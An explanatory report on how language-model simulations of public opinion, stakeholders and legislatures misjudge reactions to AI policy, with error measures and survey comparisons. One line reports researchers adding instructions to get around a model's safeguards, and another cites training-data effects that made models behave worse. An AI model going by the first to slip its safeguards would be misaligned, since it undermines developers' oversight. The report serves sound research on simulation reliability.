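# Biases in language-model simulations of how society reacts to AI policy

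## What these simulations do and what counts as a slant

Large language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, are programs that learn from huge collections of text to produce new text. Pollsters, policy analysts and designers of crisis exercises now use them to stand in for people. A model may answer a survey as a voter would, argue as a company's lobbyist would, or decide what happens next in an imagined emergency. These simulations cost little and take minutes, so they appeal to governments that want to know how society would react to a policy before announcing it. But their answers may lean in predictable directions, for example towards more conflict or more agreement than real people produce, and anyone who acts on the answers needs to know the direction of the slant.

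Suppose a ministry is drafting a law that would require companies to get a licence before training an advanced AI system. The minister wants to know whether the public will support it, what the AI companies will do, and whether parliament will pass it. A proper survey takes weeks, and officials cannot consult the companies on the draft without revealing it. Ben Warner, who advised the British prime minister on data during the pandemic, describes the same problem in Government Transformation's *Permission to go* (2026). When he worked on a government climate plan, there was no survey data on many questions and never time to collect any. Warner now runs Electric Twin, a company that sells simulated audiences.

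### Four jobs for a model

The ministry could use the model as a survey respondent. Officials write, say, 1,000 short profiles (a 58-year-old nurse who rents her home and votes Labour), a program puts the licensing question to the model once for each profile, and the officials count the answers. Researchers call this silicon sampling. Each simulated survey-taker is a synthetic respondent, or a digital twin if the profile draws on detailed data about one real person. The output looks like a poll result, such as 63% in favour, with breakdowns by age or party, but no people were surveyed. Verasight, a survey firm, compared output of this kind with its own poll of 1,500 American adults and checked separately whether the model got the national percentages, the subgroups and each individual's answer right. A model can succeed on one of these and fail on another. *AI polls are fake polls*, an essay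 on Nate Silver's website, argues that a silicon sample, unlike a poll, collects no new data because it is a model running on data that already exist.

To learn what the companies will do, the ministry needs the model to play a stakeholder, a particular actor with its own interests. The model then produces a position, a speech, a vote or a move. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes a program called Snow Globe that does this. It gives each simulated player the history of the game so far, a written description of its character, and a question about what action it takes. In one exercise, a player with a lawyer's profile was more likely to bring up legal compliance than one with a data scientist's profile. The Spectator reports that staff in several British departments have already signed up for software that imitates senior politicians, so that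 they can try out proposals on the imitation first.

Looking up what politicians have said can easily turn into predicting what they will do. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has built Parlex, a tool that searches and summarises parliamentary debates. DSIT's *Forecasting parliamentary reaction through past debate analysis* presents the tool as offering insight into how parliament might react if it debated a new policy tomorrow. But DSIT's official transparency record for the tool, *Parlex* (2025), states that it is "not intended to predict the outcome of bills, policies, or elections".

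If the ministry wants to see events unfold over several months, a person or model, called the adjudicator, must decide what follows from the players' moves. In exercises with human players, this is the job of what *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) calls the white cell, which may be one person in a simple tabletop exercise. In Snow Globe, a model takes all the players' plans and writes a story of the following weeks. The next round starts from that story, so an adjudicator that makes events slightly too dramatic in round one also makes round two more dramatic for every player.

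The last job is forecasting. The ministry asks the model for the probability that parliament will pass the law within a year, and the model returns a number such as 0.7.

Many projects combine these jobs, often with one model doing all of them. It is still useful to distinguish them, because each needs its own reference outcome, the real result to compare with the simulated one. For a respondent, this is a real poll; for a stakeholder, a real vote, statement or decision; and for a forecaster, whether the event happened. Adjudicators have no real result for comparison because the crisis is invented, so the closest reference is the same game with human players and a human adjudicator.

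### How a model is trained, and where a slant gets in

Training begins with a very large body of text. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers so that the token that actually follows gets a higher probability next time. After an enormous number of repetitions, the model can continue almost any text, including one that begins with a description of a nurse and a survey question. In the next stage, post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers, have people or other models rate its attempts, and adjust it towards the answers that score well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent gains in capability increasingly to post-training and to extra computation when the model is used, whereas earlier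 gains came largely from making models bigger.

A slant can enter first through the training text, because people write about some things far more than others. A public fight over a licensing scheme produces much more text than a scheme that companies quietly accept. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such imbalances by training fairly small models on varying amounts of text about AI systems that behave badly or well. Extra documents about bad behaviour made the models behave worse, and extra documents about good behaviour cut their misbehaviour score from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them. The experiment measured the models' own behaviour, so it is only indirect evidence about how a model would portray voters or ministers.

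Post-training can also add a slant. The ministry wants the model to play a furious backbencher, but developers train it to be a polite, reasonable and helpful assistant. If raters consistently prefer considerate answers, simulated people may be more considerate than real ones. Humans have a similar tendency to give answers that sound good to others, called social desirability bias.

The wording of the scenario, which the ministry controls, also affects the result. Hogan and Brennen simulated a crisis between two invented countries and changed only the goals they gave the two leaders. Armed conflict broke out in 1 of 20 runs when both leaders were told to avoid war at all costs, and in 14 of 20 when both were told to pursue national aims even if that meant war. An instruction like that ought to change the result, and Hogan and Brennen caution against reading much into the raw frequencies.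 The problem arises when an official writes that a company "will defend its interests vigorously", thinking of it as background, and then reports the company's hostility as a finding.

Finally, every model has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. Unless someone supplies newer information, the simulated public reacts to the licensing law as if it still lived before that date. In Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, the twins came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, a question that pollsters ask constantly. They missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions, which are closer to a question about a licensing law that nobody has heard of yet. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result.

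The opposite problem from the cutoff is leakage, which occurs when a model has access, through training or search, to the outcome it is asked to predict. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, had ChatGPT play survey respondents and rate 11 social and political groups. Its average ratings came close to those in a large American election survey from 2016–2020. But the model's training text covered American politics in those years at length, so the match gives little guidance about how well it would predict answers to a question the public has not yet been asked. Hiding names and dates may not prevent leakage, because a model may still identify the event in a disguised scenario and use information about it, as Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*.

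### Slant and random error

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so two runs of the same simulation differ. Suppose the ministry runs its simulated survey five times and gets 61%, 64%, 62%, 65% and 63% support for licensing, an average of 63%. A real poll then finds 52%. The spread of a few points among the runs is random error. The 11-point gap is a slant, an error that keeps the same direction across runs. More runs would reduce the uncertainty around the 63% average but would not close the gap.

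Verasight saw something like this when it raised the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000. If its error had been purely random, it would have shrunk with the square root of the sample size, from 6.8 points to about 2.2, but it fell only to 6.7. Polls of real people have the same weakness. Keeter (2026), in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026*, found that polls before that year's US elections got the direction right but generally understated the Democrats' advantage. An average of many such polls would vary less than a single poll but would still understate that advantage.

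Four measures turn these ideas into numbers.

| Measure | How to compute it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Signed error | Simulated value minus real value, keeping the plus or minus sign | Simulated support 63%, real support 52%: +11 points |
| Mean absolute error | Drop the signs, add up the errors, divide by how many there are: (\|e₁\| + … + \|eₙ\|) / n | Errors of +10, −6 and −4 points: 20 / 3 = 6.7 points |
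| Brier score | Average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not; lower is better | A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the law passes and 0.49 if it fails |
| Calibration | Take all forecasts with the same stated probability and check how often the events happened | Ten bills at 70% each, of which seven pass: well calibrated |

The errors in the second row show why one measure is not enough. Suppose the errors for three equally large groups of voters are +10, −6 and −4. Their average is (10 − 6 − 4) / 3 = 0, so the national figure is exactly right although every group is wrong. A ministry that looked only at the national figure would trust the simulation and then misjudge all three groups. Errors partly cancelled in this way for Verasight's twins, which were off by more than 10 points for Democrats, Republicans and independents, but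 by only 6.6 points for the population as a whole. Some of that difference may be random error, which is larger in small groups. Mean absolute error reveals the problem, but it cannot distinguish a slant from scatter because it ignores the direction of each error.

Real polls have a margin of error too. The Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 US adults about AI, with a margin of error of plus or minus 1.6 percentage points. If a simulation has a signed error of +1 point against a poll like that, the poll's sampling error alone could explain the difference.

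The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes, while calibration is how closely those probabilities match how often the events happen. Suppose a model gives each of ten bills a 70% chance and only four pass. Its Brier score is (4 × 0.09 + 6 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.33. A forecaster who knew the base rate, meaning how often similar bills pass, would have given each bill 40% and scored 0.24. The difference of 0.09 is the square of the 0.3 by which the model overrated the chance of passage. The score alone doesn't show the direction of this error, which requires comparing the 70% with the 40%. The base-rate forecaster is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which four bills will pass. A single forecast is not enough to judge calibration, however the vote turns out.

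### Why a believable transcript proves little

Training rewards text that resembles what people write in a given situation, and a wrong account of the future can resemble it just as well as a right one. An official who reads the ministry's transcript will probably find it convincing either way, because a chip company warns that jobs will move abroad and an opposition member asks who will pay for the inspectors, as people in those roles would. But if the industry accepts licensing in one run because it keeps smaller rivals out, and goes to court in the next, at least one of these plausible accounts must be wrong.

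Hallucination, the tendency to make things up, causes trouble in other uses of language models, but Hogan and Brennen call it "the key to making open-ended LLM wargames work", because someone has to invent the plans and their consequences. That is a fair defence of using the method to rehearse decisions, where the players need a situation to respond to and several different ones may be better than one. It does not support treating the story as a forecast. In *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) call convincing dialogue a weak substitute for predictive accuracy, and cite a review in which 15 of 35 studies had relied on subjective plausibility alone.

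Government Transformation gives the accuracy of Electric Twin's own product, its simulated audiences, as 96%. A number that precise can be persuasive, but it means little without the list of questions and the real answers behind it. Smith and colleagues at Pew (2026) report in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that synthetic surveys estimate public opinion poorly. Both claims could be true of different questions, so buyers have good reason to ask a vendor for its errors on questions like their own.

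### Why AI policy is an especially hard case

The ordinary way to test the ministry's simulation would be to run it on many earlier licensing laws and compare its results with what happened, but there are few such laws. Le and colleagues collected 1,260 AI policies but had only 99 bills with a settled outcome on which to test predictions of passage. Their best-scoring method used models trained after 64% of those bills, so information about the outcomes may have leaked into the training data. Most of the numerical evidence about simulations therefore comes from general surveys, elections and war games, and applying it to AI policy takes some judgement.

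Even a long list of past laws would not fully test a simulation. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, stress that nobody can observe what would have happened under the policy a government did not choose. If the simulation predicts a revolt by small firms and the ministry prevents it by exempting them, no one learns whether the prediction was right.

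Opinion about AI can also shift quickly after a new product, a wave of layoffs or an accident. When it does, last year's poll is a poor reference outcome for a simulation of this year's public, even though a model with an old training cutoff may match it closely. To separate a slant from a real change in opinion, the ministry needs a survey from about the same time as the reaction it wants to predict.

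Unlike in a simulation of reactions to a farm subsidy, the model here is an example of what the policy would regulate. The licensing law might bind the company that built it, and its training text is full of arguments and stories about AI. Luo and colleagues cite a poll in which only 26% of American voters held positive views of AI, so a model trained to be agreeable and useful must also simulate the voters who did not. These influences don't necessarily push the answers in the industry's favour, since the training text also contains plenty of alarm about AI, so the direction of any slant has to be measured.

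## Simulating public opinion

To predict what voters would think of its licensing law without polling them, the ministry has to write voter profiles, ask the model to answer a question as each voter, and weight the answers so that the sample resembles the country. The accuracy of the results depends mostly on the question, and most tests of this method use American polls about elections and general politics, not AI laws.

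### Building a silicon sample

The simplest profiles describe real survey respondents. Researchers turn each person's age, sex, race, education, income, home state and politics into a short paragraph. *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2025) gives the example of a 39-year-old Hispanic man in Florida who has some college education, earns between $50,000 and $100,000, calls himself a moderate and leans Republican. The paper is one of a series of six reports on the method by the survey firm Verasight.

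For a later report in the series, Verasight built a more elaborate system called THESEUS. It starts with 1,000 records of adult citizens from a large US census survey. These records contain no political information. Before using the language model, Verasight therefore used ordinary statistical models and about 15,000 of its own interviews to predict each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of the economy and news habits. Verasight calls the results digital twins, although each one combines a real census record with predicted opinions and doesn't copy any particular person's views.

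Next, a program sends the language model the profile, the question and the permitted answers, with an instruction to reply as that person would. Post-training can interfere with this. When Morris and Leff (2026) switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, they had to add instructions to get around its safeguards against generating the attitudes of minority groups.

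The model may return one answer per person, such as "somewhat approve". THESEUS instead asks the model for a probability for every option, such as 65% approve, 30% disapprove and 5% don't know. The choice of format considerably affects the differences between groups.

The last step is weighting. Suppose people over 65 make up 20% of the profiles but 25% of the adult population. The pollster then counts each of them as 1.25 people and everyone else as 0.94. Polling firms weight human samples the same way. Weighting corrects the mix of people, but if the model gives older people the wrong opinion, a higher weight increases that error's effect on the overall result.

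THESEUS missed the real figures by 6.6 points on average. Verasight attributes about 3.6 of those points to the guessed political traits in the profiles and about 3.0 to the language model's replies, so a ministry with perfect profiles would still have close to half of the error.

### How much to tell the model about each person

Willem Sleegers, in his overview *synthetic respondents*, distinguishes two aims. One is to reproduce the spread of opinion in a group, such as Republicans aged 30 to 45, which requires only demographic profiles. The other is to predict how a particular person would answer, which is what digital twins are for.

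Argyle and colleagues (2023) introduced the group method and the term silicon sampling in *Out of One, Many*. They gave GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, profiles of thousands of participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, and had it predict how each had voted between 2012 and 2020. In a second overview, *AI-generated survey data*, Sleegers reports a correlation of 0.90 to 0.94 between predicted and actual votes, where 1 is a perfect match. The method failed for independents. The overall result was good, but the task was easy because the profiles included party and ideology, which predict most people's votes.

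Later tests covered more than votes. Bisbee and colleagues, whose simulated averages came close to the real ones, also checked whether the synthetic answers reproduced the real relationships between traits and opinions, such as how much being religious changes someone's feelings about a group when other traits stay the same. Of these estimates, 48% differed significantly from those in the real survey, and about a third of those were in the opposite direction. These errors matter if the ministry wants to know why people object to licensing, or which of them might change their minds.

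More information about each person ought to help. Park and colleagues (2024) went furthest, interviewing 1,052 Americans for two hours each and giving the transcripts to a model. The resulting twins reproduced people's answers to a standard social survey 85% as well as the people themselves did when they retook it two weeks later. But the interviews gave no advantage in economic games, where participants decide how to divide money. Morris and colleagues are more skeptical of the results and point out that the twins also did not significantly outperform simple profiles on personality questions.

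A larger set of experiments was more discouraging. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Toubia and colleagues (2025) gave each digital twin one person's earlier answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the twin with that person across 164 new outcomes, including the sharing of misinformation. The average correlation was 0.20, so the twins' answers accounted for about 4% of the variation between people. The same model did only modestly worse without any personal information.

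These two results are less contradictory than they look, because accuracy and correlation measure different things. If 85 of 100 people answer yes to a question, a model that always says yes is right 85% of the time, yet it can't tell supporters from opponents at all. A ministry that only wants the national percentage can live with a low correlation, provided the individual mistakes cancel out. Peng, Toubia and colleagues found five distortions that make this unlikely:

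- Stereotyping: a twin's answers follow from its demographic group more closely than the real person's do.
- Insufficient individuation: twins of different people resemble one another too much.
- Representation bias: twins are more accurate for some kinds of people than for others.
- Ideological bias: twins lean towards particular views, and among other things are more optimistic about technology than their human counterparts.
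- Hyper-rationality: twins know more and reason more carefully than people do when they fill in a survey.

In the ministry's survey, a hyper-rational twin modelled on a nurse might weigh the cost of inspections against the risk of an accident, while the nurse herself might read half the question on her phone and pick the first answer that sounds sensible. Stereotyping and insufficient individuation would make each group look more united than it is.

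Adding information to the profiles can make results worse. Morris and colleagues tried four combinations of model and profile on three questions, and a different combination was most accurate on each. GPT-5 with the fullest profiles, which included voting records and each person's opinion of tariffs, came within one point of the real survey on voting for Congress but was the least accurate of the four on approval of President Trump. On immigration it missed by 11.3 points. A vendor who tunes a system until it matches the last election may therefore make it less accurate on other subjects, and the buyer would see only the election result.

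### Familiar questions and new ones

Verasight tested enough questions to show where the method works. Morris and Leff compared real and synthetic answers to 52 questions that pollsters and market researchers had submitted. The average error was 14.5 points overall, 12.1 on politics and 23.4 on health care. THESEUS, which used richer profiles and 16 mostly political questions, had smaller errors. The two sets of errors are not strictly comparable, but they follow a similar pattern.

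| Question | Average error, in points | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Vote for Congress | 1.8 | THESEUS |
| Approval of President Trump | 2.1 | THESEUS |
| Restricting Black Lives Matter protests | 2.5 | 52 questions |
| Interest in visiting a "Trump Land" theme park | 3.8 | 52 questions |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 | THESEUS |
| The federal budget | 11.0 | THESEUS |
| Awareness of recent events in Venezuela | 12.8 | THESEUS |
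| Whether AI-savvy workers face less risk of losing their jobs | 29 | 52 questions |
| Whether employers respect online degrees | 33 | 52 questions |

To judge the smaller errors, Verasight estimated how much error sampling alone would cause in a real poll. It drew 1,000 people at random from its interviews, compared their answers with those of the whole pool, and repeated this 100 times. THESEUS was about as accurate as these samples on approval and voting, but clearly less accurate on most other questions.

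Familiarity with published polls is the usual explanation for this accuracy, but it can't fully explain it. A model can reproduce Trump's approval ratings from the thousands of results pollsters have published, but Trump Land doesn't exist, and the model still got within four points. Anyone who knows how a person voted can guess whether that person would like to visit such a park. Verasight similarly concludes that THESEUS works when stable political identity predicts the answer, and that party, ideology and past vote account for over 95% of the variation in presidential approval and congressional voting. THESEUS struggles with recent news, institutions, trade-offs and subjects on which people have not made up their minds.

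Simulations can miss recent news because of the model's knowledge cutoff. The model that THESEUS used was trained before the American operation in Venezuela, so its training data could not show how many people had heard of it. A silicon sample about AI may likewise be a year out of date. In Verasight's tests, feeding live news into the system did not help. Results improved when a model researched each question, estimated the national result and shifted all the synthetic respondents halfway towards that estimate. However, such research may simply find existing polls on the question, and there would be no polls on an unannounced law.

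Companies also update their models, which can shift simulated opinion even when public opinion hasn't changed. Bisbee and colleagues sent ChatGPT the same prompt over three months and got different answers. If the ministry's simulated support for licensing fell by six points between March and June, it would have to find out whether the drop came from a change in public opinion or a model update.

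### An election that no model had seen

Elections suit the method, but a model's training data may include the results of past ones. Verasight avoided this leakage in *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* by finalizing its predictions for 14 competitive races five weeks before the vote. It wrote 1,000 profiles per state and had an OpenAI model, GPT-6-sol, estimate how likely each person was to vote for either party. It then compared the predictions with the preliminary count on November 5.

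| | Synthetic samples | Averages of real polls |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average signed error | 5.7 points too Republican | 3.8 points too Republican |
| Winners called correctly, of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The typical error here is the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared miss, which gives large misses more weight. Its square equals the square of the average signed error, or slant, plus the variance of the misses around that average. Slant made up nearly half of the synthetic samples' squared error and about a third of the polls'. If someone had known both slants in advance and removed them, the typical error would have been √(8.3² − 5.7²) ≈ 6.0 for the synthetic samples and 5.1 for the polls, so the polls would still have been slightly more accurate.

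With only 14 races, a difference of one winner means little, and the synthetic samples did fairly well for a method that questioned no voters in those states. But they still relied on human surveys, because Verasight had matched its profiles to the 2024 election result and to Pew Research Center figures on party membership. Relying on the 2024 electorate, in a good year for Republicans, may have contributed to the slant, although the polls missed in the same direction.

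The largest errors occurred among young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. These groups have no firm party loyalty that a model could use to infer their other opinions. Party loyalty may also be little help in inferring most people's opinions on a licensing law that no party has yet taken up.

### Groups that look too alike or too different

In September 2026, the Pew Research Center published its own test of whether synthetic surveys of digital twins could duplicate the results of high-quality polls. Smith and colleagues looked separately at topical questions, factual knowledge and the effect of changing the AI model. The twins were inaccurate overall and made especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Verasight had found a similar problem in its first study, where synthetic estimates of opinion among Black and Hispanic respondents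 were off by about 15 points. Smith and colleagues also report, in the chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, that synthetic respondents exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal.

THESEUS erred in the opposite direction on differences between the parties. Its simulated Democrats were not left-leaning enough and its simulated Republicans not right-leaning enough. In the Senate test, too, the synthetic samples got the direction of most divides right but understated their size. A simulation can make either kind of error and still get the national figure right. In an invented example, 60% of American adults support a licensing law, and two simulations both get that number exactly right.

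| Party | Share of adults | Real support | Simulation with shrunken differences | Simulation with exaggerated differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 40% | 80% | 66% | 94% |
| Republicans | 40% | 40% | 52% | 28% |
| Independents | 20% | 60% | 64% | 56% |
| All adults | 100% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The bottom row is the average of the parties' support, weighted by each party's share. With shrunken differences this gives 0.4 × 66 + 0.4 × 52 + 0.2 × 64 = 60. An official who saw only that column would tell the minister that the law has majority support in both parties, although most Republicans do not support it. An official who saw only the exaggerated column would expect a bitter partisan fight. Li, Li and Qiu (2025) call this problem a failure of structural consistency, meaning that accuracy at one level, such as the nation, does not carry over to the groups within it. They found severe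 cases when they asked GPT-4 and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 about abortion and unauthorised immigration.

The answer format may explain part of the disagreement between these studies. Suppose that 70% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans favour licensing, that the model estimates both shares correctly, and that the profiles differ only by party. If researchers ask the model for each person's most likely answer, every synthetic Democrat says yes and every synthetic Republican says no, so a real gap of 30 points becomes a gap of 100. This would also produce Pew's nearly universal answers. Asking for probabilities removes that problem, but the model may give estimates too close to the middle, such as 60% and 50%, which would shrink the gap to 10 points.

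Verasight's results fit this explanation fairly well. Its first study, Morris's *Your Polls on ChatGPT* (2025), asked the model for single answers. On a question about housing rules, the model put the wrong side in the lead and exaggerated support for both sides. The two studies with shrunken differences asked for probabilities, but Verasight also changed its models and profiles between studies. THESEUS also predicted party, ideology and past vote with separate statistical models, which could have produced more conservative Democrats and liberal Republicans than exist. An experiment that changed only the answer format would show whether the format is responsible.

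Simulated answers also vary too little within groups. Bisbee and colleagues found much less variation among synthetic answers than among real ones, and Li and colleagues found that minority opinions were too rare. Morris and Leff found the most extreme cases in questions that let people choose several options. The model never chose 24 of the 77 options, including one that 40% of real respondents had chosen. If the ministry asked which consequences of licensing worry people, the results could omit a concern shared by 40% of the public.

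On single-answer questions, Morris and Leff found a milder slant towards the middle. The model gave too much support to rare answers and too little to common ones, so a real 10-point difference between two options became about 8 points on average. They found no general tendency to guess too high or too low, so a plain average of the signed errors would hide the slant, which appears only when popular and unpopular answers are examined separately.

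### When synthetic samples do well

*Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante et al., 2025) compared synthetic respondents with a Chilean survey based on random sampling. On questions about trust, the models matched the human answers more than 90% of the time, although performance varied a lot between questions. Trust in institutions is a standard survey subject, so this result fits the American finding that models do best on well-covered topics.

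Electric Twin, which sells simulated audiences, can also point to a comparison with several human samples from online survey platforms. CMOtech UK, a trade news site, reports that the synthetic audience fell within the range of the human results on most questions. But on voting intention the human platforms differed by as much as 20 points, even with the same questions and quotas, so the study is better evidence that careless online polling is unreliable than that synthetic audiences are accurate. If one platform has a party at 25% and another has it at 45%, a simulation that returns 30% is within the range but could still be 15 points from the truth.

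A simulation that disagrees with an open online poll may still be right, because these cheap surveys pay anyone who signs up, and some participants may now be using AI. The Pew Research Center calculates that five automated accounts, each taking 200 surveys a day at $1 a survey, could earn $30,000 a month. Pew chooses its own participants at random and gives each a single account, which would limit a cheat to about $22 a month. A ministry that wants to check its simulation therefore needs a survey with randomly chosen participants.

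Pew and Verasight both have a stake in human surveys, and Pew openly says that measuring public opinion requires speaking to the public. But Verasight has published its prompts, successes and failures, and its conclusions mostly agree with those of academic researchers who sell neither surveys nor simulations.

### Why a new AI law is a hard question

A proposal to license the training of advanced AI has most of the features associated with large simulation errors. Few polls have asked about it, it concerns an institution that doesn't exist yet, and it trades safety against cost and speed. Party loyalty may not predict answers well until politicians take sides. The closest item in these tests, about AI-savvy workers and job losses, produced one of the largest errors, but it concerned jobs rather than regulation.

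Many people will also have no opinion on such a law. Real surveys record this, but according to Verasight, the model in its first study gave almost no "don't know" answers to the housing question, which was also new to the model. Suppose 35% of the public supports licensing, 20% opposes it and 45% is unsure. A silicon sample that matches the ratio of supporters to opponents but leaves out the unsure would show 64% support. The minister would announce the law believing that nearly two thirds of voters supported it, when almost half were undecided.

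Accuracy should improve once the parties have taken positions, because the model can then infer opinions on licensing from party loyalty, as it did for Trump Land. By then, however, the proposal is public and the ministry can commission an ordinary poll.

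## Simulating lawmakers, regulators and companies

Parliament, not the public, will vote on the licensing law, and the law's effects will then depend on regulators and the companies they supervise. The ministry can have a model play each of these actors, or ask it, as an outside analyst, how the law would affect each of them. Le and colleagues compared the two approaches using PolicyCast, their collection of AI policies and 711 published expert analyses. Their study is the closest thing to a direct test of simulated AI policy.

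Researchers gave models a summary of each policy, at most 900 characters long, and asked them to predict whether it would pass, which stakeholders it would affect, and whether each of those would gain or lose. Official records show whether a bill passed, but who gained from it is a matter of judgement. Two people independently labelled 90 pairs, each made up of one organisation and one policy, as benefit, harm, neutral or uncertain. They agreed on 72% of all the pairs, and on 95% of those where both saw either a benefit or a harm.

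### One analyst or many role-players

The main comparison covered 34 stakeholder roles, such as chipmakers and frontier AI labs, and 153 policies from 2024 or later. In the joint version, the model was told to act as a neutral policy analyst and answered a single prompt about all the roles. In the separate version, it took on each role individually, with instructions to reason only from that role's interests and say whether the policy affected the role and whether the role would gain or lose.

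Le and colleagues scored the lists of affected stakeholders with F1, which combines precision (P), the share of listed stakeholders that are affected, with recall (R), the share of affected stakeholders that the model lists. The formula is F1 = 2PR / (P + R), and a perfect score is 1. For gains and losses, they calculated F1 separately for each and averaged the two, so that a model could not score well by always giving the more common answer.

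| | GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is affected, joint prompt | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Who is affected, separate role-players | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Gain or loss, joint prompt | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Gain or loss, separate role-players | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

The joint prompt performed better than the role-players every time. In identifying who is affected, the role-players did worse than even a simple program, which scored 0.30 by measuring how similar a bill's text was to each stakeholder's name and to earlier bills affecting that stakeholder.

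Le and colleagues' explanation is that a model that sees all the stakeholders at once can weigh them against each other. A cloud company asked on its own whether a licensing law affects it can nearly always find a reason to say yes, while an analyst with a list of 34 has to decide who matters most. Models tend to list too many stakeholders even when they can see all the options. In a related test with 12 broad categories, Qwen2.5-72B found 90% of the affected ones but had an F1 of only 0.40. This implies a precision of about 26%, meaning that roughly three out of four categories it listed were not in the reference labels.

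The two prompts also differed in that one described a neutral analyst and the other a self-interested party. Asking a neutral analyst about one stakeholder at a time would show which difference matters. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, extracted the reference labels from the expert analyses, so the scores measure agreement with that model's interpretation of expert opinion.

Letting the role-players talk to each other did not help. When they read everyone's answers and revised their own once, the scores changed by at most 0.02, and 20 rounds of messages brought no consistent improvement.

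As with synthetic voters, more detailed profiles can make the predictions worse. When Le and colleagues added what each actor does, wants and fears, DeepSeek-V3's score on gains and losses fell from 0.61 to 0.45. Adding 16 examples of earlier policies and their effects then raised it to 0.72. Such examples helped in eight of nine combinations of model and method, so the ministry would probably get better predictions by collecting precedents than by writing detailed profiles.

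### Why a small trained model beat larger ones

Le and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a model about a tenth the size of Qwen2.5-72B, by training it further on examples of the task. On the 12 broad categories, fine-tuning raised its score for who is affected from 0.10 to 0.62 and its score for gains and losses from 0.51 to 0.85. The larger models, which received only instructions and sometimes a few precedents, scored at most 0.43 and 0.67.

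A model without this fine-tuning has to guess how large an effect must be to count, whereas the fine-tuned model had seen hundreds of labelled examples showing that threshold. But it may partly have learned the habits of the people and software that produced the labels, because the training and test labels came from a similar mixture of human research and automatic extraction. In a stricter test on 260 human-researched cases about named organisations, fine-tuning raised the average score for gains and losses only from 0.61 to 0.69. The larger models in these tests were trained on data up to about 2024 at the latest, so newer ones might also close some of the gap.

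### Predicting whether a bill passes

Of the 99 bills with a settled outcome, 38 became law and 61 failed. Le and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of a method's accuracy on adopted bills and its accuracy on failed bills. Random guessing gives 0.50.

| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model with the bill's text | 0.80 |
| Rule that uses only whether the bill is a US federal one | 0.86 |
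| Model with the text and earlier events | 0.89 |

The rule works because US federal bills on AI nearly always fail, while bills from other places in the sample passed much more often. A bill's text usually doesn't show whether the sponsor's party controls the chamber or whether a committee will take the bill up. The same licensing clause could have little hope of passing in one senator's proposal but be almost certain to pass in a government bill backed by a parliamentary majority. The model still did worse than the rule when the prompt included the share of US AI bills that become law.

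Earlier events, such as a scandal or a court ruling that led to the bill, seem to supply some of the missing political context, although 64% of the bills had no such events on record. These events may also reveal information about the outcome. In a check of 50 policies, 229 of the 289 events with a confirmed source came from analyses published after the bill's date. An author who knows that a bill passed is likely to mention the events that helped it pass.

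Choosing an older model doesn't necessarily prevent leakage. The version of GPT-3.5 in these tests has an official knowledge cutoff of September 2021, but when Le and colleagues asked it six questions about events from 2023 onwards, four answers contained terms specific to the real outcome. Either its training data ran later than stated or it guessed well.

The most useful figure in PolicyCast for checking a simulated legislature is the share of AI bills that became law. Le and colleagues searched 82,967 bills from six US Congresses, starting in 2015, and found 558 with titles about AI. Of these, 14 became law, or about 2.5%. If a simulator gave each of the 558 bills a 15% chance, no single forecast would look absurd, but together they would add up to about 84 expected laws (558 × 0.15), six times the real number.

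This base rate is imperfect because the last of the six Congresses had not finished its work, and because a count of titles misses proposals that lawmakers pass as part of larger bills, as they often do. It is also the wrong base rate for the ministry if its government has a majority, because most government bills then pass. The 99 test bills are not a good substitute, since 38% of them became law. A simulator adjusted to match that share would predict about 15 times too many AI laws in Congress.

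### Options in the prompt become results

If the ministry's simulated AI company announces that it will move its training abroad, then before telling the minister, officials should check whether the prompt mentioned moving abroad.

Le and colleagues tested the effect of such mentions by replaying moments from a simulation in which DeepSeek-V3 played stakeholders who proposed joint actions to each other. They took 121 cases in which a stakeholder had accepted a proposal, returned the stakeholder to its state before the proposal, and changed one part of the prompt. Another model, which was not shown which version of the prompt had been used, then judged whether the stakeholder took the proposed action.

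| What the prompt contained | Stakeholders who took the action |
|---|---|
| No proposal | 5.8% |
| The partner's full pitch, with arguments | 35.5% |
| Only the action, named as an available option | 40.5% |

Simply naming an action made it about seven times as common. The arguments had no further effect that the experiment could detect. The last two rows are both far above the first, and the 5-point difference between them is within the range of chance.

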